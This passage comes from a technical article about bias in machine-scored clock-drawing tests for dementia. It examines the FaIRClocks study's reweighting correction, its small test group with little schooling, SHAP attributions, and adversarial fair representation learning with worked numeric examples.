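Real networks have built-in assumptions, so they may still learn sensible factors. To test how reliably they do, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods, including Factor-VAE but not the RF-VAE. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random numbers used in training. They found no reliable way to pick the good models without knowing the true factors. The longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning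 of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a model can count as disentangled by one score but not by another.

Nobody has a list of the true factors for clock drawings, so the Florida group chose the settings of its RF-VAE, including the number of latent variables, by how well the resulting classifier detected dementia. The dementia labels therefore influenced the representation, even though the first stage of training did not use them. The RF-VAE in *FaIRClocks*, trained on NHATS drawings, produced a similar list of factors, which is somewhat reassuring, although it had separate factors for missing digits and a rotated face.

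The factor names may also no longer be accurate after fine-tuning, because the group chose them after the first stage and then changed the encoder while training the classifier. A variable that represented size before this change may represent something slightly different afterwards. Someone would have to check the names again on the adjusted encoder to be sure they still apply.

### What 64 by 64 pixels leave out

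Before training the RF-VAE, the Florida group's software cropped each drawing to its edges, added white space to make it square, and shrank it to 64 by 64 pixels, the only size the available RF-VAE program accepted. At that size, a digit a tenth as wide as the clock is about six pixels wide, which is often too few to tell a badly drawn 3 from an 8. Tick marks and arrowheads disappear. The two-variable model also lost the digits at 100 by 100 pixels, so low resolution isn't the only cause of the lost detail.

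This is a serious loss for a clock test, because the digits alone accounted for a third of the points in Souillard-Mandar and colleagues' simple scoring model. The RF-VAE mostly describes the shape of the face and the position of the hands, so it can miss a clock with a neat circle and the wrong numbers.

Cropping also removes the drawing's position on the page and preserves its size only indirectly. A large drawing shrinks more than a small one, which makes its lines fainter, so the factor the researchers call size actually measures how bright the lines are. Brightness can indicate size if every line starts out equally thick, as it can with a digital pen. In scans of ordinary paper, a thick pen could cause the network to represent a clock as smaller than it was.

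### Newer work on interpretable drawings

The Florida group has since used the ten factors to predict how patients fare after surgery. *Perioperative Artificial Intelligence Driven Integrated Modeling of Surgeries* (Bandyopadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined the factors with medical records and measurements from the operation. Clock features were among the important predictors in 9 of 18 combinations of surgery and outcome, and size was the most important clock feature.

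But the associations with clock size differed by type of surgery. A larger clock predicted a longer stay and higher charges after orthopaedic surgery, lower charges after neurosurgery and heart or vascular surgery, and a shorter stay after gynaecological surgery. Some groups were small, with only 173 patients in the gynaecological analysis, so chance may explain part of the inconsistency. Still, a small clock is not a general sign of poor cognition. *Using digital assessment technology to detect neuropsychological problems in primary care settings* found that people at higher cardiovascular risk drew larger clocks, the opposite of the pattern in dementia.

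Detecting dementia may not depend on the size of the clock. Morris Freedman, who helped develop the Toronto transformer, writes in Hospital News' *Pen, paper and precision* that the model can interpret a clock of any size, anywhere on the page. If so, the most accurate model in the Toronto comparison did not use size, the factor that differed most in the Florida data.

Other recent models highlight the parts of a drawing they use instead of reporting named measurements. In *Parameter-efficient Prompt Tuning of Vision Foundation Model With Adaptive Focal Loss*, Khoramdel, Hoseyni and Nikoofard (2026) kept a large pretrained image network fixed and trained a small addition that gives a weight to each patch of a drawing. A map of these weights shows which parts the model used. They tested the model on clocks, cubes and trail-making drawings (in which a person joins marks in order) by 918 people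 in Bangkok, and it reached an AUROC of 0.795. The label was a MoCA score below 25, and since all three tasks count towards the MoCA, the model was partly predicting a total from its own components.

In one example, the model wrongly flagged a person who had scored in the normal range. The weights were highest near the top of the clock, where the 12 was missing or oddly drawn, and on two unconnected lines in the trail-making drawing. Khoramdel and colleagues suggest that the lines may reflect the person's drawing style. The map helps a clinician find the part of the drawing that may have caused the mistake, but it doesn't show whether the oddity comes from illness, style or lack of practice.

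A third approach is to choose the features in advance. The drawing scorer in *MemoCare* checks whether the parts of a copied figure have valid shapes and whether two spatial relations between them are right. Its images are 224 by 224 pixels, about 12 times as many as the RF-VAE's. Its developers had few hand-drawn examples, so they generated 45,724 artificial drawings with known answers. The feature names are reliable because people defined the features before training, but the scorer can't discover a feature that nobody thought of.

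### Why named factors still carry the effects of schooling

A clinician who can see that a model flagged someone for a flattened clock face can look at the drawing and disagree. This is harder with the 2023 classifier because, although its inputs have names, it combines them in a neural network with two hidden layers, or three when it also uses facts about the person. Another method of analysis is needed to work out how much each factor contributed to a decision.

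The RF-VAE's training does not remove the effects of schooling or race, because neither appears in its loss. The total correlation penalty makes the latent variables independent of one another, but any of them can still depend on schooling. If people with little practice at drawing make less even circles, minimizing the reconstruction error trains the network to encode that unevenness so that it can reproduce their clocks. The classifier then receives the unevenness as a labelled factor, whether the cause was dementia or lack of practice.

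The Florida data also contained little from which to learn the difference. The group excluded people with less than four years of education from the unlabelled drawings and people with less than a sixth-grade education from the classification study. In that study, White participants drew 98% of the dementia clocks and 95% of the others.

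## What did the main clock drawing study find, and did its correction work?

*FaIRClocks*, a University of Florida study, examined bias against people with little schooling in machine-scored clock drawings. The researchers built three classifiers on an interpretable representation, and two of them flagged everyone with eight years of schooling or less. Reweighting the training data to correct this made the flag rates of the two education groups much more similar. It is harder to tell whether the classifiers became fairer, because the test set included only about 11 people with little schooling. These figures come from the preprint, published in October 2023.

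### The patients and the labels

The group first trained an RF-VAE on 54,027 unlabelled NHATS clocks to describe any clock with ten numbers. It then applied its encoder to clocks drawn by 863 patients aged 65 and over who came to the university's hospital before surgery in 2018 and 2019. The patients averaged 75 years of age and 13 years of schooling, and about 80% were White. All but three drew both a command and a copy clock.

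The classifiers received the ten numbers along with facts about each patient, including race, years of education and neighbourhood deprivation. Each classifier predicted one of three labels.

| Label | Patients | Tests behind it | "Impaired" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMSE | 840 | The full MMSE | A score of 25 or less |
| Attention | 731 | Listing words that begin with F, repeating digits forwards and backwards | A combined z-score below −1 |
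| Memory | 731 | Learning a list of words, recalling it later, recognising its words | A combined z-score below −1 |

The MMSE cut-off comes from *Mapping scores onto stages*, which matched MMSE scores to the stages of a longer dementia assessment. Scores of 21 to 25 matched mild dementia and scores of 26 to 29 matched questionable dementia, though the two assessments agreed poorly in the questionable range. The Florida group counted the questionable range as unimpaired. The average patient scored 26, so one more or one fewer correct answer would probably have changed many patients' labels. The researchers list as a limitation that none of the three labels is a diagnosis.

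The group trained four types of classifier on 70% of the patients and tested them on the other 30%. Logistic regression worked best for the MMSE. Support vector machines, which find the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, worked best for attention and memory.

### Everyone with little schooling was flagged

The best AUROC was 0.73 for the MMSE (from copy clocks), 0.71 for attention (from both clocks) and 0.70 for memory (from command clocks). The researchers suggest that copy clocks reveal more about attention and command clocks more about memory. The evidence for the attention claim is thin, since the AUROC for attention was 0.69 with copy clocks and 0.68 with command clocks.

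It is also unclear how much the drawings contributed, because the main results don't include a classifier given only age, schooling and the other facts about the patient. In the group's earlier dementia study, a classifier given only such facts reached an AUROC of 0.81.

The researchers then compared patients who had eight years of schooling or less with everyone else. On the MMSE and attention tasks, the classifiers had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0% for patients with little schooling. They flagged every one of these patients, however well the person had drawn the clock or scored on the other tests.

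The way logistic regression uses years of education may help to explain this. It gives each year the same effect on the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), and here it had to estimate that effect mostly from people with more than eight years. Suppose each extra year lowers the log-odds of impairment by 0.3. Someone with six years of schooling is seven years below the average, so their log-odds rise by 2.1. This multiplies their odds by about 8 and raises an otherwise average risk of 23% to 71%. Even drawing a very good clock might not bring that risk below the cut-off.

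### How reweighting works

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts, without changing any label or input. Kamiran and Calders (2011) developed it in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* for data shaped by past discrimination, such as the records of an employer who favoured men. The weights make group and label statistically independent, so the same share of each group is labelled "impaired" in the weighted data.

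The formula follows from this aim. If group g and label y were independent, the share of examples with both would be P(g) × P(y). The actual share is P(g) × P(y | g). The weight is the first divided by the second:

weight = P(g) × P(y) / [P(g) × P(y | g)] = P(y) / P(y | g)

In an example with invented labels, 24 of the 36 patients with little schooling and 180 of the other 804 are labelled impaired. That is 204 of 840 patients overall, or 24.3%.

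| Schooling and label | Patients | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little, impaired | 24 | 0.243 / 0.667 = 0.36 | 8.7 |
| Little, unimpaired | 12 | 0.757 / 0.333 = 2.27 | 27.3 |
| More, impaired | 180 | 0.243 / 0.224 = 1.08 | 195.3 |
| More, unimpaired | 624 | 0.757 / 0.776 = 0.98 | 608.7 |

The weighted numbers still add up to 36 and 804, but now 24.3% of each group is impaired. Training multiplies the error on each example by its weight, so a mistake on an unimpaired patient with little schooling counts about six times as much as a mistake on an impaired one.

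*FaIRClocks* gives the weight formula only for patients labelled impaired. If unimpaired patients had all kept a weight of 1, the correction would have been incomplete. In the example, 42% of the weighted group with little schooling would still be labelled impaired, compared with 24% of the other group. The researchers probably used all four weights, because the IBM software that Bellamy and colleagues describe calculates one for every combination of group and label.

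The effect on a model's predictions is easiest to see in a logistic regression that has group membership as an input. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, show that reweighting then shifts each group's log-odds by

shift = ln(overall odds of the label) − ln(odds of the label in the group)

In the example, the odds are 204/636 = 0.32 overall, 24/12 = 2 for people with little schooling, and 180/624 = 0.29 for everyone else. Reweighting therefore multiplies the predicted odds by 0.16 for people with little schooling and by 1.11 for the others. A predicted risk of 71% falls to 28% for a patient with little schooling and rises to 73% for a patient with more. This is much like using a separate, higher cut-off for people with little schooling.

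The formula is exact only for large samples and a model of the right form. The Florida classifiers used years of education instead of group membership, so the shift in their predictions would have matched the formula less closely. Kamiran and Calders wanted models to use the sensitive characteristic only during training, but these classifiers also required a new patient's years of education to make a prediction.

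Reweighting also can't add information that the data lack. In the example, the 12 unimpaired people with little schooling carry three-quarters of their group's weight, but only about eight of them would be in the training set. If those eight happened to draw unusual clocks, the model would still learn from them, and each one would count more than twice.

### What changed after reweighting

The table shows the results for the two tasks on which the researchers found bias against people with little schooling. The disparate impact gap is 1 − min(DI, 1/DI), where DI is disparate impact. A positive average odds difference here means the classifier flagged people with little schooling more often than others with the same label. Both fairness measures are ideally zero.

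| Task | Clocks | AUROC | Disparate impact gap | Average odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMSE | Copy | 0.73 → 0.69 | 0.48 → 0.09 | 0.37 → −0.19 |
| MMSE | Command | 0.67 → 0.64 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.41 → 0.05 |
| MMSE | Both | 0.70 → 0.66 | 0.56 → 0.05 | 0.47 → −0.12 |
| Attention | Copy | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.50 → 0.30 | 0.39 → 0.08 |
| Attention | Command | 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.46 → 0.26 | 0.37 → 0.09 |
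| Attention | Both | 0.71 → 0.69 | 0.52 → 0.27 | 0.43 → 0.06 |

Reweighting shrank every disparate impact gap and reduced AUROC only slightly. But for copy clocks on the MMSE task, the average odds difference changed sign. The classifier had flagged people with little schooling more often than other people with the same label, and after reweighting it flagged them less often. The preprint marks lower values of this measure as better, which is misleading below zero. The command classifier's 0.05 is better than the copy classifier's −0.19 because it is closer to zero.

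The two measures disagree because equal flag rates and equal error rates conflict when one group has more "impaired" labels. The copy classifier for the MMSE came close to equal flag rates but overcorrected the error rates. The attention classifiers kept a gap of about 0.3 in flag rates but came close to equal error rates, which seems better for a screening test.

The abstract of *FaIRClocks* describes the final model as performing identically in the two education groups, which is inconsistent with an average odds difference of −0.19.

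The correction also did not reduce the total number of false positives. For copy clocks on the MMSE task, specificity among all test patients fell from 72% to 70%, and sensitivity fell from 60% to 53%. The published precision (positive predictive value) suggests that about 58 of the 251 test patients were labelled impaired. The reweighted model found about four fewer of them and wrongly flagged about four more of the other 193. These changes could be chance, but they are in the direction the formula predicts, with much lower risk estimates for the few people with little schooling and slightly higher ones for everyone else.

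Ionescu and colleagues measured this effect in 3,000 rounds of simulated data with correct labels. In one setting, a minority made up 20% of the sample and had a disease rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% in the majority. Reweighting raised the share of ill people whom the model missed in the minority from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. The gap between the groups narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more ill people in the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the additional missed cases.

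The minority received the larger shift because the overall disease rate is always closer to the rate in the larger group. When the group with more disease was the majority, the share of its cases that were missed rose by only 2 points. People with little schooling were 4% of the Florida patients, so almost all of a correction would fall on them. Whether the additional missed cases are a harm depends on whether the labels were right. If a low MMSE score partly reflects lack of schooling, some of the people counted as missed were healthy.

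### What the SHAP analysis adds

To see how reweighting had changed the classifiers, the Florida group used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method for dividing a prediction among a model's inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, reveals a person's inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. The order can matter, so it averages over all possible orders:

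φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of input i, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of other inputs. f(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

A hypothetical model has two inputs, the clock drawing and years of schooling. Its average predicted risk is 25%. For one patient, it predicts 40% if only the clock drawing is known, 55% if only schooling is known and 80% if both are.

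| Input | Adds if revealed first | Adds if revealed second | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 15 points | 25 points | 20 points |
| Schooling | 30 points | 40 points | 35 points |

The two SHAP values add up to 55 points, the difference between this patient's prediction and the average.

For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the average. The earlier patient with six years of schooling, seven below the average, would have a SHAP value of −0.3 × −7 = 2.1 for education. If reweighting shrank the coefficient to −0.05, the SHAP value would fall to 0.35.

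This is roughly what the Florida group found. After reweighting, education contributed less to the predictions for the MMSE and attention, as intended, while the contributions of the other inputs stayed about the same.

The classifiers may still be unfair, because schooling is related to neighbourhood deprivation, race and the drawing itself, all of which remained as inputs. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that when a protected characteristic is correlated with other inputs, SHAP can divide the credit among them in a way that hides the source of discrimination. *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2023) found that, in census data on income, sex was among the least important inputs according to SHAP but still carried significant bias by the paper's own measure.

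An importance ranking that covers all patients is also weak evidence about a group that makes up 4% of them. The *FaIRClocks* analysis combines the ten drawing features into a single input called "image", so a clinician can't learn from the published ranking whether the shape of the face or the position of the hands mattered. This is unfortunate, because the interpretable representation was meant to make such questions answerable.

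A more direct approach is to attribute the unfairness, rather than the prediction, to the model's inputs. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) shows how to choose Shapley values that add up to a fairness measure, such as the difference in flag rates between two groups. Applying this method to the clock classifiers could show how much of the gap came from years of education and how much from the drawings.

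### Race and the memory classifier

The researchers found no education bias in the memory classifier but reported that it was unfair to Black patients compared with White patients. They reweighted the data for this task too.

| Clocks | AUROC | Disparate impact gap | Average odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.68 → 0.68 | 0.38 → 0.39 | −0.19 → −0.19 |
| Command | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.39 → 0.39 | −0.19 → −0.19 |
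| Both | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.05 → 0.26 | −0.01 → −0.09 |

The correction improved nothing. With one clock, the results barely changed, and with both clocks, a classifier whose results had been nearly even across groups became less even. Ionescu and colleagues found a similar effect in one of their simulations, where a decision tree missed ill people at almost the same rate in both groups before reweighting and at rates 4.3 percentage points apart afterward.

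The preprint's table does not name the groups that these rows compare. If they are Black and White patients, reweighting failed to correct the racial bias. If they are the two education groups, the main results contain no figures on whether reweighting corrected the racial bias. Either way, the claim that the study mitigated demographic bias is supported only for education.

If the rows do compare Black and White patients, and the signs have the same meaning as for schooling, the classifier flagged Black patients less often than White patients with the same label. That would be the opposite of the MoCA studies, in which the test flagged healthy Black participants more often. Black patients would have had fewer false alarms, more missed memory problems, or both.

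One possible reason for the lack of change is that similar shares of the two groups were labelled impaired. The weights depend only on how common each label is in each group. If the same share of each group is labelled impaired, every weight is 1 and reweighting does nothing, even if the model makes far more mistakes in one group.

Correcting for schooling does not also correct for race. As *Measuring Unfairness through Game-Theoretic Interpretability* (2019) points out, this form of reweighting handles one characteristic with two values. A developer could combine race and schooling into four groups, but the low-education group has only 36 patients in total, so some of the four would have almost no patients.

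### Eleven people in the test set

The finding that the classifiers flagged everyone with little schooling rests on very few people. Thirty per cent of 36 is about 11. If a model flags 11 out of 11 people, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its true flag rate is the rate L at which this would happen only 2.5% of the time:

L¹¹ = 0.025, so L = 0.72

The true flag rate could therefore be anywhere from 72% to 100%.

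The false positive rate is even less certain, because it depends only on the people labelled unimpaired. If four of the 11 were unimpaired, as the proportions in the invented example suggest, the same calculation gives L⁴ = 0.025 and an interval from 40% to 100%. The false positive rate among all test patients was 28%. Healthy people with little schooling therefore seem to have been flagged more often, but there are too few of them to tell whether their true rate was close to 100% or closer to half that.

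The results after reweighting are just as fragile. Because the group has four unimpaired people, one more false positive would raise its false positive rate by 25 points and the average odds difference by 12.5 points. For copy clocks, the average odds difference would go from −0.19 to about −0.07. One or two drawings could therefore account for both the apparent overcorrection and the apparent success of the command classifier.

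An inconsistent cut-off between the education groups adds a little more doubt. The methods section puts patients with exactly eight years of schooling in the low-education group, but the caption of the main fairness chart puts them in the other group. Many older Americans left school after eighth grade, so the choice could affect the results.

The researchers used t-tests to compare sensitivity and specificity before and after reweighting, and reported significant differences. A t-test needs several values for each model, but a single test set gives only one sensitivity per model, and the main text doesn't explain where the others came from. If they came from repeatedly resampling the same patients, a small p-value would show a difference for those 11 people but wouldn't establish one for other patients. The preprint also gives two accounts of the result for patients with more schooling.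 One is that performance changed significantly for them, and the other is that the balance between sensitivity and specificity did not.

Bellamy and colleagues split each of their datasets at random 25 times and found that fairness measures varied far more from one split to the next than accuracy did. The variation was substantially larger in their smallest dataset, which had 1,000 records. The Florida study had 840 patients and reports results from one split. Its researchers acknowledge that having so few patients with little schooling limits how far the findings generalize, and they call for more data on this group.

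### Do the published figures fit together?

If a classifier flagged everyone with little schooling, it should be possible to calculate the fairness measures that result. For copy clocks on the MMSE task, the published sensitivity, specificity and precision imply that the classifier flagged about 35% of the 251 test patients, or 89 people. If these included all 11 patients with little schooling, they also included 78 of the other 240, which is 32%. The disparate impact gap would then be

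1 − 0.32 / 1.00 = 0.68

The published gap is 0.48. The published average odds difference is 0.37, but it should be about 0.6, however many of the 11 were impaired.

The same mismatch appears in all six rows for the MMSE and attention. Flagging everyone with little schooling would give gaps of roughly 0.63 to 0.70, but the published gaps are 0.46 to 0.56. A gap of 0.48 would mean that the copy classifier flagged about 65% of patients with little schooling, or seven of the 11.

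The discrepancy may have arisen because the researchers calculated the fairness measures on patients outside the test set, such as those used for cross-validation, or averaged them over several models. The preprint's formula for the average odds difference also contains a misprint, a false positive rate in place of the second group's sensitivity. This doesn't explain the discrepancy, because using the formula as printed would make the expected value larger, about 0.7.

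Both versions of the result point to the same problem, since even flag rates of 65% for one group and 34% for the other are very different. But the starting rate matters for judging the correction, because lowering it from 65% to the other group's level takes a much smaller change than lowering it from 100%.

### Patients who had already failed a screen

The study trained its classifiers on patients whom nurses had referred to a neuropsychologist, so its sample was not a cross-section of older people awaiting surgery. The nurses gave patients a short screen with a clock drawing and three words to remember, and referred anyone who forgot a word or made a single error out of ten on the clock.

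*Frailty Severity on Preoperative Cognitive Abilities in Attention and Memory* (Joffe, Amini and colleagues, 2024) covers the same programme in the same two years. Nurses screened 12,880 patients and referred 2,991 (23%). Those referred were disproportionately older, Black, widowed or less educated. Of the 1,363 who completed the full assessment, 960 (70%) had at least a mild deficit in attention, memory or both.

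People with little schooling who drew a clean clock and remembered all three words were therefore missing from the data. These are the healthy people a classifier should be least likely to flag, so the false positive rate in this group probably looks higher than it would among everyone who comes to the clinic. The rate for people with more schooling is probably inflated for the same reason, so it is hard to predict how including the missing people would change the gap between the groups.

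Selecting patients by their clocks also distorts what a model can learn from clocks. Anyone in the study who had remembered all three words must have made a mistake on the clock, or the nurses would not have referred them. Patients who had forgotten a word could have drawn a perfect clock. Among the referred patients, a flawless clock was therefore a sign of a memory lapse, whereas in the general population it would be a sign of better memory. This may partly explain why the classifiers performed only moderately well. It also means that neither the original nor the reweighted models can be relied on as a first screen for people who have not yet been tested.

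## Can a representation be made to leave out schooling or race?

Fair representation learning trains a network to keep information about a group, such as schooling or race, out of the numbers it passes to a classifier. Reweighting, by contrast, changes how much each training example counts but leaves the ten numbers that describe a clock drawing unchanged. If fair representation learning worked perfectly, nobody could tell from the numbers how long a person had gone to school, so no classifier using only those numbers could flag people with little schooling at a different rate. In practice, some information about the group usually remains, and removing all of it can also remove signs of dementia.

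### Training an encoder against an adversary

*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015) proposed a system of competing networks for this purpose. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, kept its design but gave the adversary new objectives, each tied to a particular fairness measure. The system has four parts:

1. An encoder turns the input, such as a drawing, into a short list of numbers.
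2. A classifier uses the numbers to predict the label, such as "impaired".
3. An adversary uses the same numbers to guess the protected attribute, which is the characteristic they should not reveal.
4. An optional decoder rebuilds the input from the numbers and the protected attribute.

Training alternates between two steps. In one, the encoder, classifier and decoder change to make L smaller while the adversary stays fixed. In the other, the adversary changes to make L larger while the rest stay fixed. Here

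L = α × classification error + β × reconstruction error + γ × adversary's success

and α, β and γ are weights that the developer chooses. For two groups, the adversary's success is one minus its error rate in the first group minus its error rate in the second. Guessing gives 0 and perfect knowledge gives 1.

The weight γ controls how much revealing the group adds to L. Suppose that keeping information about uneven clock faces would reduce the classification error by 0.05 but raise the adversary's success by 0.10. With α = 1 and γ = 0.2, keeping it changes L by −0.05 + 0.02 = −0.03, so the encoder keeps it. With γ = 1, the change is +0.05, so the encoder drops it. With γ = 0, the system is an ordinary classifier.

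Madras and colleagues prove that the best possible adversary's success is at least as large as the gap in flag rates of any classifier using the same numbers, so if that success is zero, there is no gap. This is because an adversary can copy the classifier. The earlier invented test flagged 59.6% of people with little schooling and 22.8% of people with much schooling. An adversary that copied the test and guessed "little schooling" for everyone it flagged would be wrong about 40.4% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. Its success would be 1 − 0.404 − 0.228 = 0.368, which equals the gap in flag rates.

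This version is meant to produce equal flag rates, also called demographic parity. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the label, and the formula adds the adversary's success among people labelled impaired to its success among people labelled unimpaired. The encoder then has to hide only the differences between people with the same label.

### An early attempt to remove age

The best-known early use of this method in dementia detection dealt with age. *Deconfounding age effects with fair representation learning when assessing dementia* (Zhu, Novikova and Rudzicz, 2018) used 413 features of speech and its transcripts, such as pauses, grammar and richness of vocabulary. Older people are more likely to have dementia, but healthy ageing also changes how people speak, so a classifier can confuse the two.

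They built four models. The simple one has an encoder, a classifier and an adversary that predicts the speaker's exact age. The autoencoder adds a decoder. The consensus network splits the features at random into three parts and encodes each separately, with the encoders trained to make their outputs indistinguishable. In the entropy model, the adversary predicts only whether the speaker is older than average, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction uncertain.

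Their fairness score extends equalized odds to several age groups:

score = Σ |FPRₐ − average FPR| + Σ |FNRₐ − average FNR|

FPRₐ is the false positive rate in age group a, and FNRₐ is the share of people with dementia in that group whom the classifier misses. The ideal score is zero. If two age groups had false positive rates of 20% and 30%, and the classifier missed 22% and 15% of their dementia cases, the score would be 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.17.

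The table gives the results with two age groups. DementiaBank contains descriptions of a picture, 395 of them with the speaker's age. The Famous People data contain 245 usable transcripts of interviews, speeches and similar material from 17 public figures, including Ronald Reagan.

| Model | DementiaBank accuracy | Fairness score | Famous People accuracy | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
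| Simple | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Autoencoder | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Consensus network | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Entropy | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

Zhu and colleagues report that the best models lost only 2.56% and 1.54% of their original accuracy on the two datasets, or about two percentage points and one percentage point. Older statistical methods mostly did worse. Weighting the examples to offset age, for instance, gave a fairness score of 0.11 on DementiaBank but reduced accuracy to 0.70.

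The fairness gains are less certain than they appear in the table. On DementiaBank, the ordinary network's score of 0.17 had a standard deviation of 0.14 across test runs. With five age groups, each with only about 16 samples in a test run, the simple model improved the score only from 0.94 to 0.80, while the weighting method did better, at 0.67. The Famous People labels are also doubtful, because everyone who was eventually diagnosed counts as having dementia, even in recordings made before the diagnosis.

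The study also didn't establish that a network could predict age from these features. Its networks' age predictions for DementiaBank speakers were off by an average of 15.5 years. The standard deviation of the speakers' ages was only 9 years, so predicting the average age for everyone would have been more accurate. An encoder could defeat such a weak adversary without hiding much information about age.

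The study is now eight years old, and little later work seems to have applied these methods to schooling or race in cognitive tests. *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI* (2022) used an adversary on brain scans, and *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking* (2025) deals with speech. Most of the evidence on whether such information can be removed comes from data other than cognitive tests.

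### Do separate factors make a classifier fairer?

An adversary can learn only from people whose schooling or race is recorded. A disentangled representation, in which each number describes one aspect of an image, might help without that information. If one number captured the effects of dementia and another the effects of schooling, a classifier could learn to use only the first.

In *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello, Abbati and colleagues tested this idea on 12,600 models trained without labels on seven sets of images whose true factors, such as shape and size, were known. For each pair of factors, they treated one as the target and the other as sensitive. They then trained more than 90,000 classifiers to predict the target from the representation. They measured unfairness by how far the predictions for each value of the sensitive factor differed, on average,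 from the overall predictions.

The target and the sensitive factor were independent in these images, yet the unfairness of some representations reached 15 to 25 percentage points on five of the seven datasets. To see how this can happen, suppose that half of all people have a tremor, half press hard on the pen, and the two are unrelated. A scan shows a tremor only if the person pressed hard. The most accurate classifier flags everyone whose scan shows a tremor, which is half of the people who press hard and none of the others.

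Locatello and colleagues found that more disentangled representations tended to give fairer classifiers on all seven datasets, by five of the six disentanglement scores. This was partly because more disentangled representations also gave more accurate classifiers, but a weaker relationship remained on most datasets among representations of similar accuracy. The most accurate classifier was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time, so developers who have no data on the sensitive factor can use accuracy as a rough way to choose a classifier.

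These findings don't carry over easily to clock drawings. As the earlier example with size and tilt showed, unlabelled images alone can't determine which factors a network should separate, so a developer can't count on getting a disentangled representation. Schooling and dementia are also related, whereas the target and sensitive factor in this study were independent. And schooling can affect several parts of a drawing, including the digits, the hands and the shape of the face, so there may be no single number representing it that a classifier could ignore.

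### What a new probe can recover

The usual way to check a finished representation is to train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the protected attribute from it. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) did this with tweets. Each tweet's author was labelled Black or White based on location and dialect, and they balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time.

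They first trained an ordinary network to tell whether a tweet was positive or negative, without giving it the author's race. A probe could still predict race from the network's representation with 64.5% accuracy, even though race was unrelated to the positive or negative label in these data.

The next experiment added an adversary, whose accuracy at the end of training was 49.0%, about the level of guessing. But a new probe with the same design reached 56.0% when trained on the same tweets, and 59.7% with tweets that had played no part in the training. One likely reason is that the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains, but is fixed when the probe trains. Larger adversaries, several adversaries at once and a higher adversary weight all reduced the leak, but none eliminated it. Weights above 5 made training so unstable that the main classifier did no better than guessing.

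*10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on a much larger scale, applying eight methods to six datasets and using software that automatically searches for the best probe. Methods that added randomness to the representation or rounded it coarsely could reduce the probe's accuracy to near chance. The other methods, including the adversarial one, often could not, even when their classifiers flagged the groups at fairly similar rates.

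Cerrato and colleagues explain this with a theorem. A network can't destroy information if every layer gives different outputs for different inputs, though it can make the information hard to find. Suppose an encoder shrinks a one-point difference between two groups' scores to a ten-thousandth of a point. An adversary may miss the difference, but a probe can recover it by multiplying the scores by 10,000. The theorem doesn't cover every real network, because it assumes unlimited precision and a layer with fewer outputs than inputs may merge some inputs. A variational autoencoder such as the RF-VAE adds randomness during training, which can destroy information, but this protection disappears if a classifier later uses the average codes without the random part.

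How much a leak matters depends on who uses the representation. If a hospital shares it with other developers, it can't control what they build, and a leak would let them use schooling or race. If the hospital only uses it for one classifier of its own, it can measure that classifier's error rates in each group. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that group information in a representation is not unfair in itself, because a classifier may not use it, or may use it to make better predictions.

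### Removing schooling can remove signs of dementia

Removing too much of the information about schooling or race can do more harm than leaving some in. Suppose that 40% of people with dementia and 5% of people without it leave the hands off a clock, whatever their schooling. If 20% of people with little schooling and 10% of people with a lot of schooling have dementia, then 12% of the less-schooled group and 8.5% of the more-schooled group will leave the hands off. Missing hands are then weakly linked to schooling, but only because they are a sign of dementia. An adversary designed to equalise flag rates would still penalise the encoder for recording them.

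Zhao and Gordon (2019) show in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a classifier flags both groups at the same rate, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference in how common the condition is, here 10 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each group, a perfect test would flag 200 in one group and 100 in the other. A test that had to flag 150 in each would miss at least 50 people with dementia in the first group and wrongly flag at least 50 without it in the second.

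Clock tests already make more errors than this, so we can't tell from the theorem alone how much harm equal flag rates would do. In the running example, with separate cut-offs that equalise the error rates, the test finds 168 of the 200 people with dementia and little schooling. Lowering that group's flag rate to match the other group's would reduce this to about 152. About 50 fewer healthy people would get a false positive, but the additional missed cases would all be people with little schooling.

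The equalized odds version avoids the problem with missing hands, because people with the same label leave them out equally often in both groups. But no useful representation can satisfy both versions exactly. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that if the groups differ in how common the label is, features that reveal nothing about the group, either overall or among people with the same label, also reveal nothing about the label. For a yes-or-no test, their result for partial removal is

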